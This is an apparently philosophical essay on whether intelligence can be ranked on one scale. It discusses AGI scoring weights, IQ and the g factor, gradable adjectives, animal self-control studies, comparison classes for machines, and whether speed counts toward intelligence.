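In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the *linear model*, the view that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. This model underlies the common picture of AI rising from narrow programs through human level to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who pointed out that an AI system may far exceed people in some ways and fall well short in others, without ever being much like a person overall.

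Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but they conclude that it is not a single quantity. To get one number, we would have to divide all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type matters. If one model for doing this gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

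Using humans as the standard would be no less arbitrary. Apes are bad at spelling, but people cannot hover in the air and dodge softballs, or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Almost all of our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. It would likewise be unfair to call a language model stupid because it did nothing in a desert without electricity.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange", and expect strange intelligence to make strange mistakes. For example, an image-recognition program can mislabel a picture after researchers change it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes to show that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being that wasn't fooled by them.

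They suggest that these critics assume the linear model, because if intelligence were a single quantity, confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle would show that a program was nowhere near our level. This isn't quite right, because a single total can be high despite a few terrible results, just as a pupil can come top of the class after failing one exam. The critics also need to assume that anything able to do hard tasks can do easy ones, and that we know which tasks are easy. That further assumption works fairly well for people, and it is the one that strange intelligence casts doubt on.

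Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument works against the view that there is exactly one correct scale, but it does not rule out comparisons that come out the same on every sensible scale. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. They also say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Human abilities are not so weakly correlated.

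### The g factor

People who do better than most on one part of an IQ test tend to do better than most on the other parts too, even when the parts seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary and completing visual patterns. The psychologist Charles Spearman used *g*, for general intelligence, to name a statistical factor that captures these positive correlations. Curry (2021) explains in *g as bridge model* that *g* also helps to predict how far people go in education and how complex their jobs are. Among psychological measures, only conscientiousness predicts such outcomes comparably well.

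The correlations reduce the problem of choosing weights. Suppose three pupils score 40, 60 and 80 for language and 45, 55 and 85 for mathematics. Any positive weights for the two subjects will put the pupils in the same order. Real scores are less consistent, but the more closely abilities rise and fall together, the less often a change of weights will change a ranking. This could explain why people can call one another intelligent without first agreeing on which abilities matter most.

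Correlations between mental abilities do not show that *g* measures a single thing in the brain. The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues argued in 2006 that separate abilities could become correlated because they help one another develop. For example, being able to reason about something helps a child put it into words, and putting it into words helps the child reason about it, so over time children who do well at one will tend to do well at the other. They compared this with populations of predators and prey, which can rise and fall in related ways without a common cause. On this view, the correlations are real, but *g* summarizes them rather than causing them.

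Unlike weight, *g* is also a relative measure. Curry points out that it compares people with others of about the same age, and does not show that one person has twice as much intelligence as another. Even if *g* is a good measure of people, it is a different kind of measure from Legg and Hutter's formula, which was supposed to give an agent a score that did not depend on how any other agent performed.

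We can't infer how abilities go together in machines from how they correlate in humans. People share a basic brain structure and a long childhood in which their abilities develop side by side. But an engineer can give a machine one ability and leave out another, as Deep Blue's engineers did. Legg and Hutter add that a machine could be just a collection of special methods for answering IQ questions. For the same reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that language models' ability to score above the human average on IQ tests is enough to show that they have human-level general intelligence.

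Machines' abilities may still be related. A program that learns language and reasoning from the same material might improve at both together, much as van der Maas's team thinks children do. To find out, we would have to test many systems on many tasks, and the answer would depend on which systems we included. Among language models of different sizes, the larger ones might do better at nearly everything, but that pattern could disappear if we added chess programs and driving software. Even a strong correlation among language models would only help us rank those models against each other, not against a person or a crow.

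### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives AI systems a single score based on research into human abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones.

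Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and let each contribute up to 10 per cent of the total, "to prioritize breadth". They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
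| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (per cent)** | **27** | **57** |

Equal weights seem fair, but they are still a choice. Using the same results, we can see what other choices would do:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities equal | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20 per cent each, the other seven sharing the rest equally | 41 | 74 |
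| Working memory, storage and retrieval 20 per cent each, the other seven sharing the rest equally | 24 | 44 |
| The three memory abilities merged into one, and all eight abilities equal | 29 | 65 |

So GPT-5 could score 44 or 74 with the same answers. The last row shows that equal weights are not neutral even if everyone accepts them, because the score depends on how finely we divide the abilities. Memory makes up 30 per cent of the total if we split it into three abilities, but 12.5 per cent if we treat it as one.

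Some conclusions hold whatever weights we choose. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it scores higher overall unless we give all the weight to the three on which they tied. The partial ordering is therefore enough to rank them. The weights affect only the size of the gap, which is 30 points with equal weights and 20 if we emphasise memory.

The same is true of a score of 100 per cent, which a system gets only by earning full marks on every ability, whatever the weights are. Because each ability has a maximum, being far better than people at mathematics can't make up for having no long-term memory. Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived in this sense therefore needs to show full marks on all ten abilities, but doesn't need to defend any weights. Scores in between have no fixed meaning because they depend on the weights. Saying that GPT-5 was 57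 per cent of the way to AGI assumes that storing new memories matters exactly as much as mathematics, and the psychological theory behind the list gives no reason to think so.

However, requiring full marks excludes people who most of us would say without hesitation have general intelligence. The retired doctor who can diagnose a baffling illness but can no longer retain anything new would lose most or all of the marks for storing memories. Many people who have never learned calculus would also fall short of 100 per cent.

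## How the standard changes with the subject

Hendrycks and colleagues measured AI systems against a well-educated adult. A shepherd can call his dog intelligent without meaning that it compares with such an adult. Either "intelligent" means something different when we describe a dog, or it means the same thing and we set a lower standard. If the meaning changes, we can't sensibly ask whether a program is more intelligent than a person, just as we can't ask whether a knife is sharper than a musical note. If only the standard changes, the question may have an answer.

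### Thresholds

"Intelligent" behaves much like "tall", which linguists call a gradable adjective. The bare form of such an adjective needs a *threshold*. We learn little from "Bill is tall" until we know roughly how tall someone has to be to count as tall. A comparison class helps to set that height, so Bill may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. "Taller than" needs no threshold, because we can compare two people's heights directly.

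Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, gives the example of a chimpanzee called Lana. People who know that Lana is a chimp will take "Lana is clever" to mean that she is clever for a chimp. Klein thinks words like "clever" keep the same meaning when the comparison class changes. He imagines asking someone to sort two blocks into tall and short, and then adding several taller blocks. The block first called tall now counts as short, but the first answer was not a mistake.

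Many linguists explain this by saying that everything has a degree of height, and that "tall" means having a degree above the threshold. Klein objects that they define a degree of height using "taller than", which is what they were trying to explain. He starts from "tall" instead, and says that one block is taller than another if, in some comparison class, the first counts as tall and the second doesn't. Both theories allow the threshold to move while the blocks' order of height stays the same.

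Judging toddlers and adults by different standards doesn't show that intelligence itself is relative. We call a toddler clever for lifting a latch and wouldn't say that of an adult, but we don't conclude that the toddler is cleverer. In the same way, a tall jockey may be shorter than a short basketball player.

The comparison class for a word like "clever" can change in the middle of a sentence without changing what the word means. "The feather is light, and so is the kitchen" sounds like a pun because "light" has one meaning for weight and another for brightness. "The toddler is clever, and so is the crow" doesn't, even though we probably compare the toddler with toddlers and the crow with crows. Klein gives a similar example from a furniture shop, where a customer can point to an armchair and then a sofa and say, "This is comfortable, and that is too", meaning comfortable for a chair and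 comfortable for a sofa.

Some gradable adjectives don't need a comparison class. A rod is bent if it has any bend in it, whatever other rods are like. "Intelligent" may sometimes work like this too. An astronomer looking for intelligent life on other planets has the same minimum in mind everywhere, however clever the creatures are by the standards of their own planet. "Is this program intelligent?" could therefore mean "Is it intelligent for a program?" or "Does it reach the minimum?", and someone could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other.

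### Small elephants and intelligent snails

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach proposed a test for whether an adjective depends on the noun that follows it. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". But "this is a small elephant" doesn't split into "this is an elephant" and "this is small". If it did, a small elephant would have to be a small animal, since elephants are animals. Geach called words like "red" *predicative* and words like "small" *attributive*.

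Rind and Tillinghast, in *What Is an Attributive Adjective?*, explain the reasoning with Geach's other example, a big flea. If every flea is an animal, then anything that is a flea and hungry is an animal and hungry. The same inference works for any property we add. But we can't infer that every big flea is a big animal, so "big flea" must mean something other than "flea, and big".

By the same argument, every intelligent dog is an intelligent animal, because every dog is an animal. The conclusion is probably true, but only because even ordinary dogs are fairly intelligent compared with most animals, including all the insects. The argument itself is invalid, because it fails for snails: even the cleverest snail may be a rather dim animal. So, as with "small", we can't infer "an intelligent animal" from "an intelligent dog" without knowing something about dogs.

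With other nouns, "intelligent" works more like "red". "An intelligent footballer" can mean an intelligent person who plays football, which Hand counts as a predicative use. In that case we are comparing the footballer with people in general. The noun is therefore a clue to the comparison class but doesn't determine it.

Rind and Tillinghast find a second idea in Geach's paper: some adjectives have no complete meaning without a noun. "That thing in the distance, whatever it is, is good" is an empty remark, because nobody can judge whether a thing is good without knowing what it is. "Intelligent", however, is meaningful on its own. Suppose a researcher sits behind a screen and hears something open one unfamiliar lock after another. She can sensibly say, "Whatever is in there is intelligent", before she finds out whether it is a child, a cockatoo or a robot, though she may be less impressed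 if it turns out to be a locksmith.

Geach's main interest was the word "good". He denied that it must be ambiguous, or express approval instead of describing anything, just because a good knife and a good stomach have different features. Some philosophers had drawn that conclusion, and Geach replied with an analogy from arithmetic. We multiply 2 by 2 to get its square and 3 by 3 to get its square, so there is no single number we can multiply every number by to get its square. But "square of" is not ambiguous, and the square of 3 doesn't depend on anybody's tastes. Similarly, if we call a crow intelligent for bending a wire and a child intelligent for telling a good story, it doesn't follow that the word is ambiguous or that the judgment depends on who makes it.

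The comparison with "good" also raises the question of whether "intelligent" refers to amounts of a single thing. A tall jockey and a tall basketball player have different amounts of the same thing, but a good knife and a good stomach don't, and it would be silly to ask which of them is better. "Intelligent" seems to fall somewhere in between. Most people would readily say that an adult is more intelligent than a crow, but many would want to know what we meant if we asked whether the crow is more intelligent than a sheepdog. Klein himself says that "clever", which covers several abilities, doesn't put everyone in a single order. To show that "intelligent" is like "tall", we would have to find something that crows, dogs and children all have in different amounts, and studying the word can't tell us whether such a thing exists.

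### The same score at eight and eleven

IQ is a useful case because its comparison class is explicit. Psychologists originally calculated it as a ratio:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A child's *mental age* is the age at which the average child gets the same score. An eight-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old has an IQ of 10 ÷ 8 × 100, or 125. This formula doesn't work for adults, because average scores don't keep rising throughout life. If they stopped rising at 16, an average person of 40 would have a mental age of 16 and an IQ of 40.

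Modern tests avoid this by measuring how far somebody is from the average for their age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for the age group) / standard deviation for the age group

The *standard deviation* measures how widely a group's scores are spread around the average. Anyone who scores one standard deviation above the average for their age has an IQ of 115.

Suppose Leila, who is eight, and Marcus, who is eleven, take the same test, and each gets 30 questions right:

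| | Leila | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | 11 |
| Score | 30 | 30 |
| Average for the age group | 24 | 36 |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 6 |
| Calculation | 100 + 15 × (30 − 24) / 6 | 100 + 15 × (30 − 36) / 6 |
| IQ | 115 | 85 |

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, Leila did better than about 84 per cent of children her age, and Marcus did better than about 16 per cent of his. The older formula gives similar results. If the average score rises steadily from 24 at age eight to 36 at age eleven, it is 30 at nine and a half, so Leila's IQ is about 119 and Marcus's about 86.

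The two IQs are relative to age, but we calculated them from a score that isn't. A child whose IQ stays at 100 from eight to eleven has improved, because she answers 36 questions correctly at eleven, up from 24 at eight. IQ is therefore an example of how a standard can depend on the subject even though everyone is scored on the same underlying scale.

However, we don't compare people's intelligence the way we compare their height. If Leila and Marcus were both 135 centimetres tall, she would be taller for her age, but nobody would say that she was taller than him. If they got the same test score, many of us would say that Leila is more intelligent than Marcus, not just more intelligent for her age. A moving threshold can't explain this, because "more intelligent than" doesn't need a threshold.

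One explanation is that intelligence is relative to age, and Hand's account offers another. If intelligence is ease of learning, Leila has more of it because she reached the same level three years earlier. Age then matters only as evidence, just as we need to know how long a journey took to work out its speed. This explanation works better for Leila and Marcus than for the toddler and the adult, because of Chen's objection about how well children learn. People seem to compare current abilities in some cases and how quickly they were acquired in others, without always noticing which they are comparing.

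### Comparing species

If crows, dogs and people have different amounts of one thing, it should be possible to measure it by giving them the same task. Evan MacLean and a large group of colleagues tried this in 2014 with self-control, which is at least relevant to intelligence, since an animal that can't stop itself from repeating an old response will have trouble with a new problem. They tested 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two tasks:

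- In the *A-not-B task*, an animal learned that food was always in one place. The experimenters then moved the food while the animal watched. Looking in the old place counted as an error.
- In the *cylinder task*, an animal learned to get food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at the side. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one. Reaching straight for the visible food, and bumping into the cylinder, counted as an error.

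Squirrels and gerbils tended to go back to the old cup, according to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a press release about the study. Across all the species, those with larger brains tended to do better. Absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to body size, so in this case a measure that ignored the kind of animal worked better than one that adjusted for it.

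An average of MacLean's two tasks may combine two different abilities, so it is less clear what the animals succeeded at. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, analysed results from five tasks that other researchers had given to several primate species. All five were supposed to measure the ability to hold back a response. If they measured a single ability, species that did well on one should have done well on the others, but the tasks fell into two groups. The A-not-B task, which MacLean used, fell into the same group as a test of waiting for a larger reward. The other group included reaching round a transparent screen, which is a lot like MacLean's other task, reaching into a transparent cylinder.

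The link with brain size is also weaker than it first looked, because MacLean's team tested very few kinds of bird. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did about as well as great apes, with much smaller brains. Parrots do badly on the cylinder test, but they are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which seems to require more self-control than reaching round a cylinder. The fault may therefore lie with the test, a possibility raised in the full title of *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*.

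The British psychologist Euan Macphail had raised this problem for all such comparisons in 1985, in *Vertebrate Intelligence*. One species may do worse than another because it is less intelligent, but also because it sees less well, cares less about the reward or finds the movement awkward. He called these other influences *contextual variables*. A parrot that pecks at a transparent cylinder, for example, might have trouble seeing the surface. Macphail thought that nobody had yet ruled out such explanations for any difference between species. He therefore recommended assuming, until somebody proved otherwise, that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative" in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans, which would mean that a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee.

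Macphail was right that a low score may have many causes, but his conclusion goes too far. Failing to prove that a goldfish is less intelligent than a chimpanzee doesn't prove that they are equal, and it isn't obvious why we should assume equality by default. Evidence for a difference may also be hard to publish. In a reply to Macphail, Thomas objected to his demand for consistent reports that a species had failed at a task. Researchers have trouble publishing failures, usually because nobody can rule out a contextual reason for them.

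Later researchers have mostly accepted Macphail's warning without accepting that all species are equally intelligent. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, concludes that intelligence does vary between species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) is closer to Macphail's position. It finds that the abilities of nonhuman vertebrates differ only in degree, not in kind, and suggests that species differ mainly in how much experimenters have to allow for contextual variables. That could itself be a difference in intelligence, because a species that solves a problem however it is presented copes with a wider range of circumstances than one that solves it only when everything has been arranged to suit it.

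### Which comparison class suits a machine?

Macphail's problem suggests why we normally compare dogs with dogs. Dogs have similar senses and bodies, so if one opens a gate and another doesn't, the difference is more likely to be in their intelligence. Comparing eight-year-olds with each other helps in a similar way, because they have had about the same amount of time to learn. When we call something intelligent "for a machine", we are comparing it with a much more varied group. Thermostats, chess computers and language models are all machines, and even two language models can differ in how much text their developers trained them on and how much computing power they use to answer a question. A machine has no obvious comparison class, so we have to choose one.

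Suppose a program answers 70 out of 100 questions about difficult medical cases, and that we have the following scores to compare it with:

| Comparison | Score | How good is 70? |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 15 | Far better |
| A typical specialist | 80 | Worse |
| The best specialist in the world | 95 | Much worse |
| All specialists working together | 100 | Much worse |
| A typical rival program | 75 | Slightly worse |
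| Last year's version of the program | 50 | Much better |

Every answer in the last column is correct. Two people who agree about all six scores could still argue about whether the program is intelligent if one is comparing it with a typical adult and the other with a specialist. The argument should end once each says which comparison they are making.

A typical adult has never studied medicine, so a score of 15 shows a lack of training more than a lack of intelligence. A specialist is a better comparison in this respect, because both the specialist and the program have had a chance to learn the subject. But a program that is worse than a specialist at medicine might be nearly as good as specialists in fifty other subjects, which no specialist is. Comparing it with one kind of expert at a time would not show this breadth.

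People who compare machines with "humanity" may mean the best person at each task or everyone together, and these standards are very different. No single doctor in the example can answer all 100 questions, but for each question there is somebody who can. A program could be better than any individual who has ever lived and still know less than people know collectively.

Comparing a program with its rivals is useful for a buyer, but the standard rises as the rivals improve. If the average rival's score rises from 75 to 90, our program will look much less intelligent, although it will still answer the same questions correctly. Similarly, Leila's IQ would fall from 115 to 85 if she still scored 30 at the age of eleven. Comparing a program with its own earlier versions avoids this problem and shows whether its developers are making progress. It doesn't show how well the program performs, because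 a new version can beat the old one even if both do terribly.

The right comparison depends on what we want to know. A hospital deciding whether to let the program check diagnoses should compare it with the doctors who would otherwise check them. A patient far from any doctor may do better to compare it with her own guess. The hospital and the patient can agree about both comparisons, so the standard doesn't depend on who is judging.

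It can be hard to keep calling the program intelligent once someone has mentioned the best specialist in the world. A remark by the philosopher David Lewis, which Klein discusses, helps explain why. Lewis noticed that people in conversation easily expand the range of things they are considering but find it hard to narrow it again, and that this makes the wider view seem truer. He saw no reason to trust that impression. The judgment that the program is not really intelligent compared with a great doctor is no more correct than the judgment that it is brilliant compared with last year's program.

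### Where the subject ends

We also have to decide whether we are comparing a language model alone or the model together with the software connected to it. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers often connect it to tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a file where it can keep notes, and it may perform very differently with them than without them.

Suppose our medical program gets its 70 with a search engine and 50 without, and that the typical specialist gets 80 with reference books and 60 without:

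| | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 50 | 70 |
| Typical specialist | 60 | 80 |

The specialist outscores the program when neither has references and when both do. But if only the program has them, it scores 70 to the specialist's 60. Someone who wanted the program to look intelligent could accurately report that result. Someone with the opposite aim could compare the program's 50 without references to the specialist's 80 with them.

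Giving both sides the same help makes the comparison fairer, but we still have to decide who deserves the credit. We don't usually count tools against the subject. A crow that uses a stick to reach food looks more intelligent for it, because the crow had to choose the stick and work out what to do with it. If the retired doctor who can no longer form new memories keeps a notebook, and she decides what to write down and when to consult it, we would say that she is managing intelligently with its help. If her daughter writes the notes and tells her which page to read, some of the credit belongs to the daughter.

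We can treat a model's tools in the same way. If the model works out that it needs a fact, searches for it and recognises the right answer, the search is part of what the model did well. If an engineer has written a separate program that recognises each type of question and sends it to the right database, much of the success is the engineer's, as with the automatic door. It makes sense to judge the whole system in either case, particularly for somebody who only wants to use it. But we can't tell from a high score for the whole system how intelligent the model is, and if the developers later improve the search engine, the score may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

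## Whether quickness counts

A faster computer can make a program more useful without changing what the program does. Suppose our medical program takes an hour to answer its 100 questions, and its owners move it to a computer on which it takes a minute. It still gives the same 70 correct answers. Few people would call it more intelligent, yet we call clever people "quick" and stupid people "slow".

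"Quick" can mean three things. *Speed of performing* is how long a subject takes to do something, and *speed of learning* is how soon it becomes able to do it. *Timeliness* is whether a response comes soon enough to be useful. Suppose Hugo translates a page of Turkish in ten minutes and Ines takes twenty, but Hugo spent five years learning Turkish and Ines only one. Hugo performs faster, but Ines learned faster. If a surgeon needs the page within thirty minutes, both translations are timely and Hugo's extra speed makes no difference. If she needs it within fifteen, only Hugo's is useful.

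Each of these could be a criterion for intelligence or only a sign of it, as owning a lot of books may be.

### Speed of performing

We often give the least credit for the fastest responses. A blink is faster than any thought, and an adult lifts a latch much faster than a toddler, but we praise the toddler. Speed affects our judgement mainly when the subject has to work something out. If two equally experienced chess players find the same winning move, one in ten seconds and the other in an hour, most people would think the faster player cleverer.

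Even then, speed may matter as evidence of how somebody reached the answer. Suppose two people each open an unfamiliar lock in five minutes. One tries everything in turn, while the other studies the lock and opens it at the first attempt. We would be more impressed by the second, though both took the same time. We might also think better of the slow chess player if we learned that she saw the move at once and spent the rest of the hour checking it for traps.

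In some places people connect intelligence with slowness. In 1974 the psychologist Mallory Wober published a study of how the Ganda people of Uganda understood intelligence. He asked people to place *obugezi*, the Ganda word he translated as "intelligence", between pairs of opposite adjectives. Villagers linked it with being slow and careful, whereas teachers and more Westernised Ugandans linked it with speed.

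This is limited evidence that not everyone counts speed of performance as part of intelligence. *Obugezi* may be closer to "wisdom" or "prudence", and English speakers don't expect wise people to hurry either. The ratings also show only what people associate with the word in general. A villager who admires an elder for thinking all night before giving advice may still call a child bright for understanding something immediately. A single scale from "slow" to "fast" can't distinguish being slow to answer from being slow to understand.

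Sternberg and Kaufman report that many cultures don't share the Western emphasis on mental speed, and that some distrust work done very quickly. But they also cite a study in which Malay students valued speed as part of intelligence, while Australian students stressed academic skills and adapting to new events, so the difference isn't simply between the West and everywhere else.

### Reaction times

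Psychologists have studied whether people with high test scores also respond faster in very simple tasks. In a typical experiment, a light comes on and the person presses a button as fast as possible. Adding lights and buttons makes the task harder.

Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, combined 172 studies covering 53,542 participants. They found that people who did better on intelligence tests tended to be faster, and that for some measures this link tended to be stronger when the task was more complex. Younger adults also reacted faster than older adults. Slower reactions needn't lower an older person's IQ, because IQ is scored against people of the same age.

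One of the stronger links involves *inspection time*, the shortest time someone needs to see something to judge it with a certain level of accuracy. In the test, two vertical lines of different lengths flash up, and then a pattern covers them so that no image lingers. The person says which line was longer and can take as long as they like to answer. According to Sternberg and Kaufman, the correlation with IQ is about 0.4, which they call a bit higher than is typical.

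The square of a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.4 means that inspection time accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in IQ. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 63 out of every 100 people with faster than average inspection times have an above-average IQ, compared with 37 out of every 100 slower people. We would therefore often be wrong if we used inspection time to guess whether somebody had an above-average IQ.

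Some psychologists think that mental speed produces high scores on intelligence tests. Curry mentions Arthur Jensen, who wanted to explain general intelligence by the speed of basic mental processes. But Jensen's theory could be true without making fast reactions a criterion for intelligence. In one pair of studies, people whose nerves carried signals faster along the arm tended to have higher IQs, though a later study did not replicate this. Even if the result had held up, nobody would judge a friend less intelligent after learning that the nerves in her arm were slow.

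### Speed of learning

Speed of learning is more plausibly a criterion. It is central to Hand's account, and Curry says that many people count being "quicker on the uptake" with new problems as intelligence. He says they also count finding the best solution instead of just any solution, and understanding a method well enough to use it elsewhere. So a slow learner could compensate in other ways, as we would expect if speed of learning is one criterion among several.

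We usually judge speed by hours of study, though, rather than by the calendar. Suppose one student learns Turkish in a year of weekly one-hour lessons, and another reaches the same level in six months of studying eight hours a day. The daily student finished sooner but needed over 1,400 hours, compared with 52 for the weekly student. Most people would say that the weekly student learned more easily.

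This matters especially for machines, because a program can fit a great deal of practice into a short time. A program that plays a million games overnight has learned quickly by the clock, but a person playing ten games a day would need about 274 years to play as many. A comparison of how easily the two learn should therefore be based on the number of games each played rather than the time each took.

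### In time to be of use

Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that speed, in the sense of timeliness, is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it fast enough to look after itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is.

Dennett starts from a story about intelligent beings who live in a two-dimensional world. Someone had objected that they couldn't have brains, because a brain needs many connections and in two dimensions the wires would have to cross. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then do everything a solid one does, only more slowly. But he thinks the delay would make it useless in our world.

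Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might consist of beer cans tied together with string. Both would eventually give the same answers, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett says we might therefore call the fast machine "literally a mind", but not the slow one.

Suppose the program reasons just as a sensible person does. At a millionth of the speed, its responses would take this long:

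| What it has to do | Normal speed | A million times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Get out of the way of a lorry | 1 second | about 12 days |
| Reply to a remark | 2 seconds | about 23 days |
| Choose a chess move | 3 minutes | nearly 6 years |
| Prove a theorem | 1 week | about 19,000 years |

The slow machine is hopeless at avoiding lorries. But if its opponent is patient enough, it plays chess exactly as well as the fast machine, and its proof is just as good. Both machines reach the proof by the same steps, so we could hardly call the reasoning brilliant in one and stupid in the other.

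Dennett accepts that only relative speed matters. If everything around the slow machine slowed down by the same factor, it would avoid lorries just as well as its twin does. Timeliness therefore depends on how a subject's speed fits its surroundings, not on what kind of subject it is or what the judge values.

This makes it doubtful that timeliness is part of intelligence itself. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would be too slow to join their conversations, but no less intelligent than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* uses a similar example to defend our ability to understand language. It also reports that the philosopher Tim Maudlin, unlike Dennett, thought even extreme slowness was compatible with thinking.

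Dennett's word "practically" makes his claim easier to defend. The slow machine can reason intelligently but can't act intelligently when it has to act soon. For example, stepping aside 12 days after the lorry has passed is not intelligent, whatever reasoning led to it.

An intelligent subject would also take its own speed into account. A person who knew that she thought very slowly would stay away from busy roads and decide in advance what to do in an emergency. In a story from Dennett's *Brainchildren*, a robot called R1D1 fails to allow for the time it has. It considers pulling a wagon out of a room and starts to work out the consequences. It has proved that the walls would not change colour, and is working out how often the wheels would turn, when a bomb goes off. A faster processor might only have let R1D1 prove more useless theorems before the explosion. R1D1 needed to recognise which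 consequences mattered and when to stop thinking, and its failure to do so seems unintelligent.

Our reluctance to credit very slow systems may also be a mistake. Dennett was replying to John Searle's Chinese room, an imaginary case in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle says nothing in the room understands Chinese. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks we agree too easily because the room works so slowly. He compares it to waving a magnet in the dark. This produces no visible light because nobody can wave a magnet fast enough, so the darkness doesn't show that light isn't an electromagnetic wave. Pinker may be right that slowness affects our intuitions, but a much faster room might still not understand Chinese.

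Searle objected in The New York Review of Books that Dennett simply assumed that anything behaving as if it had a mind has one. The objection is fair against Dennett's claim that the right program, running fast enough, would be a mind. It does not affect the more modest claim that acting intelligently requires acting in time, because acting in time can be necessary for intelligence without being enough for a mind.

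### What a machine spends

A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but we give it little credit because it only follows a fixed routine. We may also think less of a program that solves a hard problem if it needs vastly more time, computing power or attempts than a person would. Needing more time doesn't imply the same thing about a program's intelligence as needing more computing power or more attempts.

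Elapsed time is the least informative measure of a program's intelligence, because an owner can often buy more speed. Suppose a program needs 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours, to solve a puzzle on one processor. If the work divides evenly among 10,000 processors, the program finishes in five seconds. It has done the same calculations and is no more intelligent than before. The price of the computation is also a poor guide, because it falls whenever processors get cheaper.

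The amount of computation is more informative, because it doesn't change when the owner buys more processors. Mental effort is a rough parallel in people. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a 1988 study in which Richard Haier and his colleagues scanned the brains of people solving visual puzzles. The more intelligent people used less glucose, the brain's fuel, which suggests that they needed less effort. But Haier's team later found a similar pattern in practised players of the computer game Tetris. Low effort can also come from practice, and a program that solves a puzzle with little computation may have been trained on many like it.

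The number of attempts often matters most. Anyone can open a three-digit combination lock by trying all 1,000 combinations, and nobody would call that clever. Similarly, a program that produces 1,000 answers, one of them correct, has not solved a problem unless it can tell which answer is correct. If a person picks out the correct answer, that person deserves some of the credit.

Recent tests of AI systems differ in whether they count speed. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves but not the thinking between them. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among the ten abilities they score. If we leave speed out and weight the other nine equally, GPT-5's total rises from 57 to 60 per cent and GPT-4's stays at about 27.

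Adding a score for speed to the other scores doesn't work well as a way to account for timeliness. A system with full marks for everything except speed would get 90 per cent even if it took a month to answer a simple question. Its other abilities would be worthless in an emergency, but its slowness would hardly matter for a question that could wait a year.

We could avoid this by reporting how much a system gets right within several time limits. Suppose two programs and a person try the same 100 problems, with these invented results:

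| Problems solved within | A minute | An hour | A day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Program B | 5 | 55 | 90 |
| Person | 30 | 65 | 75 |

Program A does best when given a minute, the person when given an hour, and Program B when given a day. The testers should also report how much computing power each program used and how many answers it could try, because Program B's 90 would be much less impressive if it had a thousand guesses at each problem. A single score would hide these differences, which matter because an emergency call centre and a historian dating a manuscript would have good reason to choose different programs.

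## Flexibility and the response to something new

A routine is often the quickest way to do something, but it works only while circumstances stay the same. An adult who lifts a latch by habit gets through the door sooner than someone who has to study the latch first. If a locksmith replaces it with one that slides sideways, the habit no longer works, and the adult has to figure out how to open the door.

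*Flexibility* means changing one's behaviour to suit the goal when circumstances change. A fly that bumps into one part of a window after another varies its behaviour, but not flexibly, because it takes no account of what has already failed. We give flexibility so much weight because success in familiar conditions can come from practice, instinct or an engineer's foresight. When conditions change, the old routine usually stops working, so a subject that still succeeds is probably relying on more than that routine.

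### Descartes's universal instrument

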